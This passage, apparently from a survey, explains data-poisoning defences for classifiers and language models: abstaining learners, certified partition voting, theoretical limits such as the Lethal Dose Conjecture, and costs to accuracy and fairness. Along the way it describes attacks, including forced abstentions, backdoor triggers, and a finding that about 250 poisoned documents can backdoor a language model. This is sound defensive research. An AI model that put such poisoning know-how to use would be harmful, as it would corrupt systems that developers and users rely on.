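where η is the corrupted share of the training data and ε is an allowance for the limited size of the training set. With nine features, η at 1% and ε at 0.1%, this gives 19.8%, so the learner stays confident on over 80% of inputs. With 512 features the formula gives 149%, which rules out nothing. The corrupted share would have to be below about 0.09% to keep the figure under 20%.

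### If the true rule is outside the family

Now suppose that the data are clean and the points from 28 to 32 are genuine exceptions with the true label "yes". For an input of 30.5, the best threshold that answers "no" makes five errors, all on the exceptions, and the best one that answers "yes" makes 18. The learner wrongly returns "no", with a level of 17, because it considers only thresholds and so can't distinguish a genuine exception from poison.

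Balcan and colleagues also cover cases in which no rule in the family is perfect. The defender must then state how many errors the best rule would make on clean data. If that number is three, the learner has to consider every threshold with up to eight errors, and in the original example it abstains between 42 and 59 instead of 45 and 56. The guarantee is also weaker, because a confident answer can be wrong, though only if every low-error rule in the family is wrong about that input too. The guarantee therefore offers little protection for the exceptions, since every good threshold gets them wrong.

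A defender could avoid such mistakes by choosing a much larger family, but the learner would then abstain on almost every input. A large neural network can usually fit any labelling of its training data. If the defender adds copies of Ana's photo labelled "Ana", the network fits them along with the rest of the data, and it fits copies labelled "stranger" just as well. Both error counts are zero, so the learner abstains. It also abstains on every other input outside the training set, even when the defender is certain that there is no poison. This is the main objection to the method, because the classifiers that people most want to protect are neural networks.

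### Assuming that the true rule is simple

Blum and Saless (2025), in *Regularized Robustly Reliable Learners and Instance Targeted Attacks*, reply to this objection by ranking the rules in a flexible family by complexity. The defender chooses a complexity measure and a budget b. For each of the two labels, the learner finds the simplest rule that gives the test point that label and makes at most b errors on the training data. It returns the label with the simpler rule, along with the complexity of the other label's rule. The returned label is correct if at most b training points are corrupted and the true rule is simpler than the other label's rule.

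One possible measure for inputs on a line is the number of times a rule switches between "yes" and "no". A threshold switches once. In the example with exceptions from 28 to 32, the true rule switches three times. The learner's answer for 30.5 depends on the budget:

| Budget | Label for 30.5 | Correct if the true rule has |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | yes | fewer than five switches |
| 2 to 4 | abstain | |
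| 5 | no | fewer than three switches |

With a budget of five, the learner can treat all the exceptions as poison, so it returns "no", as the threshold learner did. But it now also outputs the condition under which this answer is correct, and the true rule doesn't meet that condition. A user who suspects that there are exceptions therefore knows not to rely on the answer.

Another measure, better suited to face recognition, treats a rule as simple at an input if the decision boundary is far from that input. Suppose four photos labelled "Ana" are within a distance of 0.4 from a new photo, and the defender allows for up to three poisoned examples. If the new photo showed a stranger and the true boundary were more than 0.4 away, all four photos would have to be poisoned. So the label "Ana" is correct if at most three examples are poisoned and the true boundary is more than 0.4 away.

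This is a nearest-neighbour method. For four nearby photos of Ana to guarantee a correct answer, the defender must also assume that photos the extractor treats as this similar show the same person, and the extractor itself must be free of poison. The training data can't confirm the limit on complexity or the budget.

Blum and Saless give fast algorithms for both measures. A third measure, based on the gap between classes across the whole dataset, is tractable with two labels but NP-hard with three or more. Blum and Saless acknowledge that the guarantees can require a great deal of computation in general. Nobody in this line of work has yet shown how to compute them efficiently for an ordinary neural network.

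### Attackers who want silence

An attacker who stays within the budget can't make a robustly-reliable learner attach a guarantee to a wrong answer, but may settle for making it abstain. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022), the successor to *Wild Patterns*, classes indiscriminate attacks as attacks on availability because they deprive legitimate users of a working system. Forcing a cautious system to abstain can have the same effect.

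An attacker also needs fewer changes to force an abstention than to cause a wrong answer. In the original threshold example, the learner labels an input of 42.5 "no" with a level of 7. If an attacker relabels the three points from 48 to 50 as "yes", the level falls to 4, and a defender who requires 5 has to abstain. Getting the learner to answer "yes" with a level of 5 takes at least six changes, such as relabelling the points from 41 to 46. The rule that required nine of 11 neighbours to agree had the same weakness.

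An attacker can change which inputs the classifier abstains on without increasing the total number of abstentions. Relabelling the points from 46 to 50 moves the abstention range from 45–56 to 40–51, which is still 11 units wide. If inputs are spread evenly, the abstention rate stays the same, and a defender who monitors only that rate will not notice that the classifier is abstaining on different people.

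Attackers who can only insert examples have less power over a learner of this kind. Blum and Saless point out that such attackers do best by inserting nothing. The learner already considers every rule with at most b errors, and an extra example can only give some of those rules more errors and eliminate them. The learner therefore abstains most when the data are clean, and these abstentions result from allowing for an attack that may never happen. An attacker within the budget can cause new abstentions only by deleting or altering examples.

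Before deploying a system, a defender can estimate how many inputs an attacker could make it abstain on. The defender doesn't know whether the available data are clean, so Balcan and colleagues calculate the estimate from all rules that make up to three times as many errors as the attacker's budget. In the threshold example, that limit is 15 errors, and the defender can be sure that no attack within the budget could have made the system abstain on an input below 35 or above 66.

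An attacker might alter the input instead of the training data. Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023) studied this case in *Reliable learning in challenging environments*, assuming clean training data and a true rule from a known family. They call an input safely reliable if no permitted alteration can make the learner abstain on it. For straight boundaries and well-behaved data with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, an attacker who can move each input by 0.05 can make the learner abstain on at most about 10% of inputs, plus a term that shrinks as the training set grows.

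### Mistakes against wrongful abstentions

Two papers from February 2026 study a system that keeps learning while in use, such as a spam filter that gets feedback from its user. The system receives inputs one at a time, answers or abstains, and then learns the true label. An attacker may add any number of inputs, but their labels are all correct. A wrong answer counts as an error, and so does abstaining on an honest input, but abstaining on an attacker's input does not.

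Yu and Blanchard (2026), in *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions*, proved that reducing one kind of error can increase the other, even for a very simple family of rules. For any learner and any α between 0 and 1, some attacker can cause an average of at least

T<sup>α</sup>/32 mistakes or T<sup>1−α</sup>/2 wrongful abstentions

over T inputs. With a million inputs and α at 0.5, a learner that makes fewer than 31 mistakes on average must wrongly abstain at least 500 times. With α at 0.25, keeping the average below about one mistake takes at least 15,800 wrongful abstentions.

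*Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* (Edelman and Goel, 2026) explains why these errors can't be avoided. Suppose the million inputs are divided into 1,000 blocks of 1,000, and the attacker makes every other block look just like the only honest one. In each block, one of about 1,000 possible inputs has the label "yes", and the learner can't know which until it appears. Answering "no" to a new input is therefore wrong about one time in 1,000, and about one abstention in 1,000 falls in the honest block, where it counts as an error. Whatever the learner does, it makes on the order of √T errors, or 1,000 here.

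These are worst cases, and a learner that knows how honest inputs are distributed can do much better. Abstaining is still worthwhile. Edelman and Goel note that clean-label attacks can prevent a learner that must always answer from reliably learning even a straight boundary between points in a plane. They show that if the learner may abstain, its total errors over T inputs grow roughly as T<sup>2/3</sup>, so its error rate falls towards zero.

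### A door, a spam filter and a medical alarm

How much an attacker gains by making the system abstain depends on what happens next. If the door stays shut, Carl still can't get in, but someone who wants to keep Ana out of the office succeeds. Having a receptionist check Ana's passport solves this problem, because the passport doesn't depend on the training photos. Sending people to a tired guard who waves them through would make it worse, because Carl could then poison the data just to be sent to the guard.

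A spam filter that abstains must still decide what to do with the message. If it delivers the message, a spammer only needs to make it abstain. If it withholds the message, the contractor who wanted a rival's bid to disappear can succeed the same way. SpamBayes puts such messages in a separate folder, which helps if the user checks it before the bidding deadline. An attacker who can fill that folder with thousands of messages can keep the user from finding the bid in time.

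It is dangerous to treat a medical alarm's abstention as a sign that nothing is wrong, because the patient may be deteriorating while the monitor stays quiet. Sounding the alarm at every abstention is safer at first, but staff who hear too many false alarms start to ignore them. If a ward's monitors produce 2,000 readings a day and abstain on 1% of them, the nurses have 20 extra checks to make, which may be manageable. An attacker who raises the abstention rate to 20% increases that to 400.

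Yu and Blanchard suggest human review for medical diagnosis and self-driving cars, and a cautious default for content moderation. Human review answers the objection only if the person can decide in time, has evidence the attacker has not corrupted and can review as many cases as an attacker could cause. A doctor who can examine the patient may meet all three conditions. A driver who has two seconds to take the wheel probably doesn't, so the car needs to be able to act safely on its own, for example by slowing down.

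## How much poison any defence can survive

Levine and Feizi's vote had a median certified radius of 509 changes on MNIST but 9 on CIFAR-10. A better defence might raise both numbers, but part of the difference comes from the tasks, since a classifier needs fewer examples to recognise a handwritten 1 than a cat. Researchers have therefore looked for limits that apply to every possible defence on a given task.

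### Limits on the average error

In 1984, Leslie Valiant introduced a standard mathematical model of learning from examples, and a year later he added malicious errors to it. In this version, each training example has a fixed probability η of coming from an attacker, who can choose any input and any label. Valiant suspected that learning might be feasible only if η was very low.

Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, proved that a learner can guarantee an error rate below ε only if

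η < ε/(1 + ε)

No algorithm can guarantee an error rate of 10% unless η is below about 9%, however many examples it has. The proof constructs two rules that lead to identical training data. In a simplified version, one photo makes up 10% of all inputs, and the two rules differ only on that photo. Among 1,000 clean examples, it appears 100 times. The attacker adds 100 copies with the other label, which is 9.1% of the new total of 1,100. The photo now appears equally often with each label, and if the learner picks the wrong one, it misclassifies 10% of all inputs.

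If the learner tossed a coin each time it saw this photo, it would be wrong on only 5% of inputs, whichever rule was true. Blanc (2026) proved in *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* that random answers can halve the worst-case error in general. Blanc also studied a stronger attacker, who sees the clean examples before choosing which to replace. If this attacker replaces 10% of the examples, the best possible guarantee is an error rate of 20% with fixed answers and 15% with random ones. The guarantee improves to 10% if the learner also has a large set of trustworthy inputs, even without labels.

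Random answers would not help at the office door, where Carl could simply try again until the coin let him in.

### The Lethal Dose Conjecture

These limits assume that the attacker wants to raise the average error. An attacker with one target can concentrate all the planted examples on it. *Learning and Certification under Instance-targeted Poisoning* shows that learning is still possible against such an attacker if the number of planted examples grows more slowly than the training set. For example, it might grow as the square root of the training set's size, which allows 100 planted examples out of 10,000 but only 1,000 out of a million. If the attacker can plant a fixed share of the data, they can in some cases push the error rate close to 100%, even for classifiers with straight boundaries.

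This leaves open how large a share a particular task can tolerate. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, proposed that the answer depends on how many clean examples the task requires. Take one input, and let n be the smallest number of clean examples from which some learner gets its label right with a certain probability, such as 90%. According to the conjecture, when the training set has N examples, an attacker can defeat any learner by changing on average at most about

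N/n

examples, up to a constant factor. Defeating the learner means that it gives the right label no more often than a random guess would.

If a task needs 500 clean examples and the training set has 50,000, the limit is on the order of 100 changes, or 0.2% of the data. The constant factor is unknown, so the true limit could be 30 or 300. Roughly, the reason is that with 100 poisoned examples in the training set, a random sample of 500 contains one on average, so the learner can no longer count on finding enough clean data.

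The number n can differ between inputs. Wang and colleagues point out that a handwritten 1 is usually easier to learn than a 6, 8 or 9, and should therefore be harder to poison. They also had to exclude learners that don't use their training data, such as the door that labels everyone "stranger", because no poison can affect them.

### Two sources of data that look alike

The main argument for the conjecture compares two possible sources of training data, U and V, under which the input has different correct labels. Let δ be their total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. If δ is 0.2%, we can draw examples from U and V in pairs whose members differ only 0.2% of the time.

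With 100 such pairs, the chance that any pair differs is at most 100 × 0.2%, or 20%. At least 80% of the time, then, a learner trained on the 100 examples from U receives exactly the same data as one trained on the 100 from V, and it cannot give a different answer. In general, if the probability of answering "Ana" has to differ by τ between the two sources, the learner needs at least

τ/δ

examples, which is on the order of 500 here.

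An attacker can use the same pairs, replacing each example from U with its partner from V. Most examples are identical to their partners, so this changes only δN examples on average, or 100 out of 50,000. The result is indistinguishable from clean data drawn from V. A learner that would be right about V now gives V's label, which is wrong because the data came from U. If the learner would be wrong about V, it fails on clean data from V, without any attack.

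A small δ therefore makes a task harder to learn and easier to poison. The method resembles Kearns and Li's. Balcan and colleagues used a similar construction to show when a learner must abstain.

### The proved cases

Wang and colleagues proved the relationship for some simple tasks. In one of them, a perfect feature extractor has already sorted all inputs into k clusters, and the learner only has to find out which label belongs to which cluster. Suppose the clusters are the faces of 100 employees and the labels are their names. To name Ana, the learner needs to have seen a labelled photo of her, or to have seen so many of the other names that it can work hers out by elimination. With 100 random examples, the chance of having seen one of hers is

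1 − (1 − 1/100)<sup>100</sup> = 63%

so the learner needs on the order of k examples.

Suppose the training set has 10,000 photos, about 100 per person. The attacker picks another employee, Ben, and swaps his name with Ana's on every photo of either of them, which means relabelling about 2N/k = 200 photos. The poisoned data look exactly like clean data from a company where Ana is called Ben and Ben is called Ana, so any learner that takes its names from the data must swap its answers too. The number of examples needed is proportional to k, and the poisoned share that defeats every learner is proportional to 1/k, as the conjecture predicts.

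Another proved case has m inputs with unrelated labels, so the learner can only memorise them. It needs on the order of m examples to have a good chance of seeing the target input. The attacker deletes every copy of the target, about N/m of the N training examples, and the learner can then only guess its label.

The third case is closer to real data. Each of k classes forms a round, bell-shaped (Gaussian) cloud of points, and the learner must decide which cloud's centre is nearest to the input. Here Δ measures the nearest centre's margin over the second nearest. The proofs show that learning takes at least about k/Δ clean examples and that changing a share of about Δ/k of the training examples defeats any learner. These figures are inversely proportional, but the number of clean examples needed could be much larger than the minimum.

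For other tasks, including image classification with neural networks, the statement remains a conjecture. Nobody appears to have published a general proof or a counterexample since 2022.

Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues (2022), in *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning*, did prove a related result about the average over inputs. It uses the VC dimension d of a family of rules, which is the largest number of points that the rules can label in every possible way. Thresholds have a VC dimension of 1, and straight boundaries through the origin with 512 features have one of 512. If some rule in the family is perfect and the attacker can replace a share η of the examples, the best error rate that a learner can guarantee is on the order of

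d · η

This fits the conjecture. A learner generally needs on the order of d/ε clean examples to reach an error rate of ε. Setting the tolerable share η to 1/n then gives ε/d, the same relationship. With 512 features and 0.01% of the data poisoned, the formula gives an error rate of 5%, but the constant is again unknown. The result also describes the worst distribution of inputs for each family, whereas the conjecture is about each task separately.

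### Noisy labels

A simple example suggests that the conjecture needs a restriction. Suppose that 51% of people label a certain photo "yes", and the learner has to find the majority label. In the alternative source, 51% label it "no", so δ is 0.02, and the argument from pairs gives a minimum on the order of 50 examples. The learner actually needs about 4,100 labels for their majority to be right 90% of the time. With a million labels, N/n is about 240, but "yes" leads by about 20,000 votes, so the attacker has to flip about 10,000 labels to overturn the majority.

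The discrepancy grows without limit as the labels approach an even split, so no constant factor can account for it. The conjecture therefore seems too pessimistic for noisy labels, though it may still hold where every input has one clear label. The same problem affects the Gaussian case when Δ is small.

Noise can also help the attacker. Suppose the learner sees 10,000 tosses of a fair coin and has to predict the next one, which the attacker already knows. One side usually leads by fewer than 200 tosses, so altering 100 tosses, or 1%, is enough to reverse the majority about 95% of the time. A learner that always follows the majority will then nearly always be wrong, although it could have been right half the time by guessing. The share the attacker has to alter shrinks as the number of tosses grows. Hanneke and colleagues proved that no learner without randomness can avoid this kind of problem.

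Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues (2025), in *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning*, found that a learner can solve this problem by using randomness. For the coin, it can follow the majority in a random sample of about 1/η tosses. If 1% of the tosses are altered, a sample of 100 contains one of them on average, which rarely changes the majority. For general families of rules, the best achievable error is about √(dη) above that of the best rule, ignoring logarithmic factors. When η is small, this is much worse than the dη achievable on noise-free data. With a VC dimension of 1, and ignoring constants, a learner can keep the extra error to 1% with 1% poison in noise-free data, but with only 0.01% in noisy data.

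### Why voting may be close to the best possible

If the conjecture holds, voting among models trained on separate partitions is nearly the best defence against poisoning. Suppose again that a base model needs 500 examples and the defender has 50,000, enough for 100 partitions. If 75 models vote for the right label and 25 for the runner-up, the lead is 50 votes and the certified radius is about 25. Under the conjecture, no defence could withstand more than a fixed multiple of 100 changes, so another method could improve on the vote only by a constant factor.

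The learner that Hanneke and colleagues used to reach their limit also takes a vote among models trained on separate partitions of the data. It makes about seven times as many partitions as there are examples the attacker can replace. If the attacker can replace 50 of 50,000 examples, for instance, the learner trains 350 models on about 143 examples each. The attacker can poison the training data of at most 50 models, so the vote can be wrong only if at least 125 models trained on clean data are also wrong.

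The main way to improve such a vote is to find base models that learn from less data. If 250 examples were enough instead of 500, the defender could train 200 models, and the same share of votes would give a radius of about 50.

Wang and colleagues tested this with data augmentation, which makes altered copies of training images, for example by rotating them or changing their colours. With a standard set of alterations, their base models matched the accuracy of Levine and Feizi's using half as much data on CIFAR-10, and between a quarter and a third as much on the traffic signs. Because each model needed less data, they divided the training set into more partitions. At similar certified accuracy, the number of changes that the vote could withstand roughly doubled on CIFAR-10 and more than tripled on the traffic signs.

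They credit the gain to augmentation alone, but they also trained the new models for three to five times as many passes over the data, with smaller batches and a lower learning rate. These changes may account for some of the gain. The gain did not depend on alterations chosen for the dataset. One of the two sets of alterations that worked on CIFAR-10 was designed for ImageNet, and the set used for traffic signs was designed for house numbers.

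The conjecture also implies that a defence far better than voting must contain a more efficient learner. The nearest-neighbour certificates of Jia and colleagues seemed to be such a defence, since they withstood many more changes on CIFAR-10 when low clean accuracy was acceptable. Their advantage came largely from comparing images by the directions of their edges, which requires no training data. Partition voting did about as well when Wang and colleagues gave the base models the same edge features and let them vote only if they found a similar enough training image.

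### Certificates compared with known attacks

Known attacks often do much less damage than certificates allow for. Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, set certified accuracy beside the strongest indiscriminate attack then known against neural networks:

| Dataset | Certified accuracy of a vote | Accuracy of one undefended network under attack |
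|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0% with 1% poison | falls from over 99% to about 90% with 3% poison |
| CIFAR-10 | 0% with 0.5% poison | falls from 95% to 81% with 3% poison |

Both zeros follow from the number of models. The MNIST vote had 1,200 models, and 1% of the 60,000 training images is 600, enough to overturn even a unanimous vote. The CIFAR-10 vote had 500 models, so 250 poisoned images are enough. But in Levine and Feizi's experiments, a vote among 1,200 models still certified half of the MNIST test images against 448 changes, about 0.75% of the training set.

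The gap could mean that the guarantees are loose or that the attacks are weak. Suya and colleagues favour the first explanation. Certified accuracy treats each test image separately, whereas an indiscriminate attacker has to use the same poisoned examples for all of them. The assumption that a single poisoned example ruins a base model also makes the guarantees pessimistic.

Their experiments with linear classifiers provide some support. Four leading attacks, each adding 3% poison, did similar damage on any given dataset, but the damage varied greatly between datasets. The error rate rose by less than 4 percentage points for telling handwritten 1s from 7s, by about 9 for telling dogs from fish, and by over 30 for the Enron emails. Classes that are far apart and tightly clustered are harder to poison, especially if the attacker cannot plant extreme values. For data with a single feature and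 a bell-shaped distribution, the researchers could work out the best possible attack, and the existing attacks did about as much damage.

Attacks on neural networks are harder to judge because nobody can calculate the best one. On MNIST, with 3% poison and a small network, one attack raised the error rate by only 1.1 percentage points. A later attack from the same group raised it by 9.6 points, so the first result greatly understated the possible damage. Suya and colleagues still doubt that 0.5% poison could reduce a network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to zero, since networks have so far been harder to poison than linear classifiers.

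The gap is smaller for targeted attacks, which are a fairer comparison because a certificate also concerns one input at a time. The 50 images that Shafahi and colleagues planted in CIFAR-10 and the 500 that Geiping and colleagues altered were often enough to change the label given to a chosen image, though only on single networks without a vote. It is therefore risky to assume that a low certified radius is too pessimistic when the attacker targets a single input. For the average error over thousands of inputs, the guarantees are almost certainly too pessimistic.

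### More data and a fixed number of poisoned documents

If tolerance is proportional to N/n, a training set ten times as large should withstand ten times as much poison. Yet Souly and colleagues found that about 250 poisoned documents could plant a backdoor in a language model, however much clean text it was trained on.

These results are compatible because the conjecture concerns the best possible defence, while the language models had no defence. Each was a single model trained on all the data, so every poisoned document could influence it, and adding clean documents did not cancel the effect of the poisoned ones. A single model corresponds to a vote with one partition, so its certified radius is 0 however much data it is trained on.

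Suppose a useful language model needs a billion tokens of text. A developer with 260 billion tokens could train 260 models on separate partitions, and 250 poisoned documents in different partitions could spoil nearly all of them. With 26 trillion tokens, the developer could train 26,000 models, and the same documents could spoil fewer than 1% of them. The extra data would protect the system, but each model would still have learned from only a billion tokens.

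## What the demand for support costs

Splitting the training data makes both ordinary classifiers and language models less accurate and usually slower. The loss of accuracy is likely to be largest on inputs that resemble few training examples.

### Accuracy with a thousand classes

Most tests of partition voting use benchmarks with 10 or 43 classes. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Wang and Feizi, 2023) tests Deep Partition Aggregation on ImageNet, with all 1,000 classes and 1.28 million training images, shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels. The first row of the table shows a single network trained on the full training set.

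| Partitions | Images per class for each model | Accuracy | Right label among first 100 guesses | Total training time | Time to classify 50,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,281 | 52.5% | 97.0% | 5.3 hours | 13.6 seconds |
| 3 | 427 | 35.9% | 92.7% | 3.7 hours | 26.6 seconds |
| 4 | 320 | 32.1% | 92.0% | 3.3 hours | 29.9 seconds |
| 7 | 183 | 26.0% | 88.7% | 3.0 hours | 44.7 seconds |
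| 9 | 142 | 23.6% | 86.9% | 2.9 hours | 56.0 seconds |
| 16 | 80 | 18.3% | 83.2% | 2.9 hours | 77.9 seconds |

Splitting the training data into just three partitions cuts accuracy from 52.5% to 35.9%. The defender gets little certified protection in return, because a vote among three models can withstand at most one insertion or deletion, and a vote among 16 can withstand at most eight.

Most of the loss in accuracy comes from training each network on less data. The researchers also made the networks narrower as the number of partitions grew, but this mattered much less. A network of the width used for four partitions was 50.7% accurate when trained on all the images and 24.0% accurate when trained on a quarter of them. Shorter training may explain some of this drop, because every network made 20 passes over its images, regardless of how many it had.

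Wang and Feizi propose a rule for how many partitions a dataset can be split into. The defender divides the number of training examples, N, by the number one model needs to come close to the desired accuracy, n. The Lethal Dose Conjecture uses the same ratio, N/n. To estimate it, the defender can train single models on smaller and smaller shares of the data, which is much quicker than training a full set of base models for each possible number of partitions.

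If the defender only needs the right label to be among the first 100 guesses for 90% of images, the rule allows three partitions, because a single model achieved 90.9% with a third of the data and 85.7% with a quarter. The rule is slightly cautious, since a vote among four models reached 92.0%. A defender who wants to keep the original accuracy of 52.5% can have only one partition, so there is no vote.

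Voting can still stop attacks much larger than its certificate covers. Wang and Feizi put a black square in the centre of some training images and gave them all the same wrong label. With a one-pixel square in 1,281 images, the backdoor worked on 67.4% of test images with a single network and on 0.4% with 16 partitions. Each of the 16 models had the same share of poisoned images as the single network, but only about 80 in total, which was too few to learn such a faint trigger. This fits Souly and colleagues' finding that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share. A square 16 pixels wide was easier to learn, and with 384 poisoned images, voting lowered the backdoor's success rate only from 98.3% to 97.3%.

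### Computing time

Voting doesn't have to make training slower, because each image is used to train only one model. A model trained on less data can also be smaller. The computation in most neural networks grows with the square of layer width, so Wang and Feizi divided the width by the square root of the number of partitions. With 16 partitions, each network was a quarter as wide and should have needed about a sixteenth of the computation. All 16 together would then take about as long to classify an image as the original network.

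Training time fell from 5.3 hours to 2.9, but the time to classify the test images rose from 13.6 seconds to 77.9. One reason is that the last layer, which calculates a score for each of the 1,000 labels, shrinks only in proportion to the width. Sixteen such layers at a quarter of the width need four times the computation of the original. Classification time should increase less for tasks with fewer labels.

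Classifying 50,000 images takes 77.9 seconds, or about 1.6 milliseconds per image, which is too short for someone waiting at a door to notice. But a company that classifies billions of images would have running costs almost six times as high. Some other voting methods, such as Finite Aggregation, also require more computation for training.

### Splitting the data of a language model

Suppose a developer has 10 trillion tokens of text and, like Souly and colleagues, trains on about 20 tokens per parameter. That is enough text for one model with 500 billion parameters, or for 100 separate models with 5 billion each. Running all 100 small models to produce a token takes about as much computation as running the large one, because they have 500 billion parameters in total. Training them takes about a hundredth as much computation as training the large model.

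Splitting the training data among many small models reduces ability. A model with 5 billion parameters is far weaker than one with 500 billion, and voting can't supply knowledge that none of the models has. Even if all the models agreed, the developer would need at least 500 partitions to guarantee an answer against 250 poisoned documents, which would limit each model to at most a billion parameters.

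Nobody appears to have tried this with pretraining data on a large scale, but two groups split fine-tuning data in 2026. In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) divided 50,000 examples of an AI agent choosing among 150 software tools into 500 parts, and fine-tuned a separate copy of a one-billion-parameter model on each part. By vote, the copies chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning. In the median test case, changing the result to a particular wrong tool would take about 249 insertions or deletions.

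Running the 500 models one after another on a single graphics processor increased the time per answer from 0.3 seconds to 150. Running them in parallel would bring it back to 0.3 seconds but require far more hardware. Fine-tuning only the last three layers made the system about six times faster, but accuracy fell to 54% and the median radius to 163. The main comparison is with a model that had no fine-tuning, so it doesn't show how much splitting the data reduced accuracy.

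Longer answers are harder to certify because each token depends on the ones before it, so an attacker who can change one token can change everything that follows. Ghitu and Wicker split a set of human preferences among 20 models. Against one changed example, a simple vote certified only about the first six tokens of an answer on average, and against nine changed examples it certified less than one. Adding a second round of voting raised these averages to about eight tokens and one token.

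Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026), in *Defense via Consensus*, avoid having to run many models after training. They fine-tune a separate teacher model on each source's data. The teachers then generate new training answers together, and a single final model learns from those answers. In the simplest version, each possible next token gets the lowest probability that any teacher assigns to it, and the system then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. As a result, behaviour found in only one teacher rarely appears in the new answers.

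In one test, two sources both taught the model to end its answers with a joke, and each also taught a different unwanted opening word. The final model ended 94.1% of 320 answers with a joke and never used either opening word. It takes no more compute to run than an ordinary model, but it has no certificate.

### A person with 30 photos

Average accuracy can hide large losses for people with few training examples. Suppose a face recognition system spreads its training photos at random over 50 partitions, and 30 of them show Ana. The chance that a given partition contains none of her photos is

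(1 − 1/50)<sup>30</sup> = 54.5%

On average, about 27 of the 50 base models are trained on no photos of her, about 17 on one, and six on two or more. For someone with 300 photos, every model would usually be trained on at least one.

Ana's result depends on how those 27 models vote. If they spread their votes among many names and none gets more than five, Ana wins 23 to 5, and her certificate covers nine changes. But if the only other label is "stranger", all 27 will probably choose it, and Ana loses 27 to 23. The wrong answer is even certified, because changing one training photo could not reverse it.

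With ten partitions, nearly every model would have a photo of Ana, but a vote among ten models can withstand at most five changes. The defender could instead copy her photos into all 50 partitions. Every model would then recognise her face, but a single poisoned photo under her name would also reach every model.

### Answers that rest on one example

Cases with little support may be too common to ignore. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argues that many datasets are long-tailed, meaning that rare cases make up a large part of them. Photos of birds, for example, show many species from many angles, and most combinations are rare.

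When a training set contains only one example of some combination, the learner can't tell whether it is a freak that will never recur or the first of many. A learner that ignores all such examples will also ignore the useful ones. To do as well as possible on average, it has to memorise them. Feldman defines how far a learner memorises the label of example i as

P(correct label for i after training with i) − P(correct label for i after training without i)

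In one numerical example, 50,000 training examples come from 50,000 possible subgroups, and the frequency of a subgroup is inversely proportional to its rank. About 17% of the examples are each the only one from their subgroup. With ten classes, the best possible learner has an error rate of about 15%, and failing to learn from these lone examples adds about 7 percentage points.

A certified radius of 1 or more guarantees that changing any single training example would not change the answer, so an answer that is correct only because of one example must have a certified radius of 0. Feldman similarly argues that poisoning defences that limit how much one example can change a prediction also limit memorisation, which can lower accuracy.

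*What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (Feldman and Zhang, 2020) measured how common such dependence is. Feldman and Zhang trained 2,000 networks, each on a random 70% of ImageNet, and compared those trained with a given image to those trained without it. For 1,462 of the 50,000 test images (2.9%), including a particular memorised image in the training set raised the chance of a correct answer by at least 15 percentage points. For 1,298 of these, only one training image had such an effect, and it usually looked similar to the test image.

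This supports the theory, but 2.9% is a small share, and most of these answers probably don't depend entirely on one image. However, the method measures the effect of removing one training image at a time, so it can miss answers that rest on two images, because removing either one may make little difference. Removing the roughly 32% of training images that the networks memorised most lowered accuracy by about 3.4 points, compared with 2.6 points for removing the same number of random images. Memorisation mattered far less on MNIST, where the images vary much less.

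*Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that a model can also benefit from combining what it memorised from several rare examples. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, cautions that it is unclear how far the theoretical results apply to typical datasets.

### Unequal accuracy across groups

If limiting the influence of single examples harms rare cases, it should harm small groups more than large ones. Feldman calculated the effect for two groups, one with 50,000 training examples and the other with 10,000, each containing 5,000 subgroups. Halving the learner's ability to memorise raised the error rate by about 1.5 percentage points in the larger group and 3.5 in the smaller.

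The best measurements come from differential privacy. Private training usually caps the size of each example's gradient and then adds random noise. Examples from a rare class tend to have large gradients because the network hasn't yet learned the class, so the cap reduces their influence most. A rare class also has fewer examples to outweigh the noise.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, tested this on MNIST after cutting the number of training images of the digit 8 from 5,851 to 500. Ordinary training gave 97% accuracy on 8s and 99% on 2s, whose number was unchanged. Private training gave 77% on 8s and 98% on 2s. The cap alone and the noise alone each lowered accuracy on 8s only to 93%, so most of the loss came from combining them.

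The same pattern appeared in data about people. A network learned to classify gender from 29,500 photos of lighter-skinned faces and 500 of darker-skinned ones, and private training reduced its accuracy more on the darker-skinned faces. When the task was to classify the mood of tweets, with 60,000 in standard American English and 1,000 in African-American English, accuracy fell much more on the smaller group. Size was not the only factor, since private training worked well on reptiles in a set of nature photos even though they were a fairly small class.

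These networks did not vote, so a closer comparison is PATE, a privacy method that trains separate models on separate parts of the data, much like Deep Partition Aggregation. The models vote on the labels of public images, with noise added to the votes, and a final model learns from the resulting labels. *DP-SGD vs PATE* (Uniyal, Naidu and colleagues, 2021) tested it on MNIST with 500 images of the digit 8 and 5,000 of every other digit. With 50 models, accuracy on 8s was about twice that of the private training method Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov used.

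Uniyal and colleagues varied the number of models and found that ten worked best. With 250 models, accuracy on 8s was close to 0%. Each model had only two images of an 8 on average, compared with 20 of each other digit, which puts an 8 in much the same position as Ana with her 30 photos. The advantage over private training also disappeared on a set of house numbers, where both methods classified fewer than 5% of the digits in the reduced class correctly.

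Tran, Dinh and colleagues (2021) found, in *A Fairness Analysis on Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles*, that PATE can create differences in accuracy between individuals and between groups. *On the Fairness Impacts of Private Ensembles Models* (2023) identifies the number of models as a direct cause. But adding models does not always widen these differences. The survey *Differential Privacy and Fairness in Decisions and Learning Tasks* (2022) explains that the privacy noise is less likely to change the result of a vote when many models take part.

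Researchers have measured harm to groups of people under private training, and harm to an artificially rare digit under noisy voting. Nobody appears to have measured how a plain partition vote, without privacy noise, treats minorities. It probably harms them, since a model can't recognise a face it has never seen, but the results from private training don't show by how much.

### New facts and new attacks

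A certificate covers every change within the budget, whether the new examples are true or false. If a wrong answer can withstand 22 insertions, 22 accurate new examples can't correct it.

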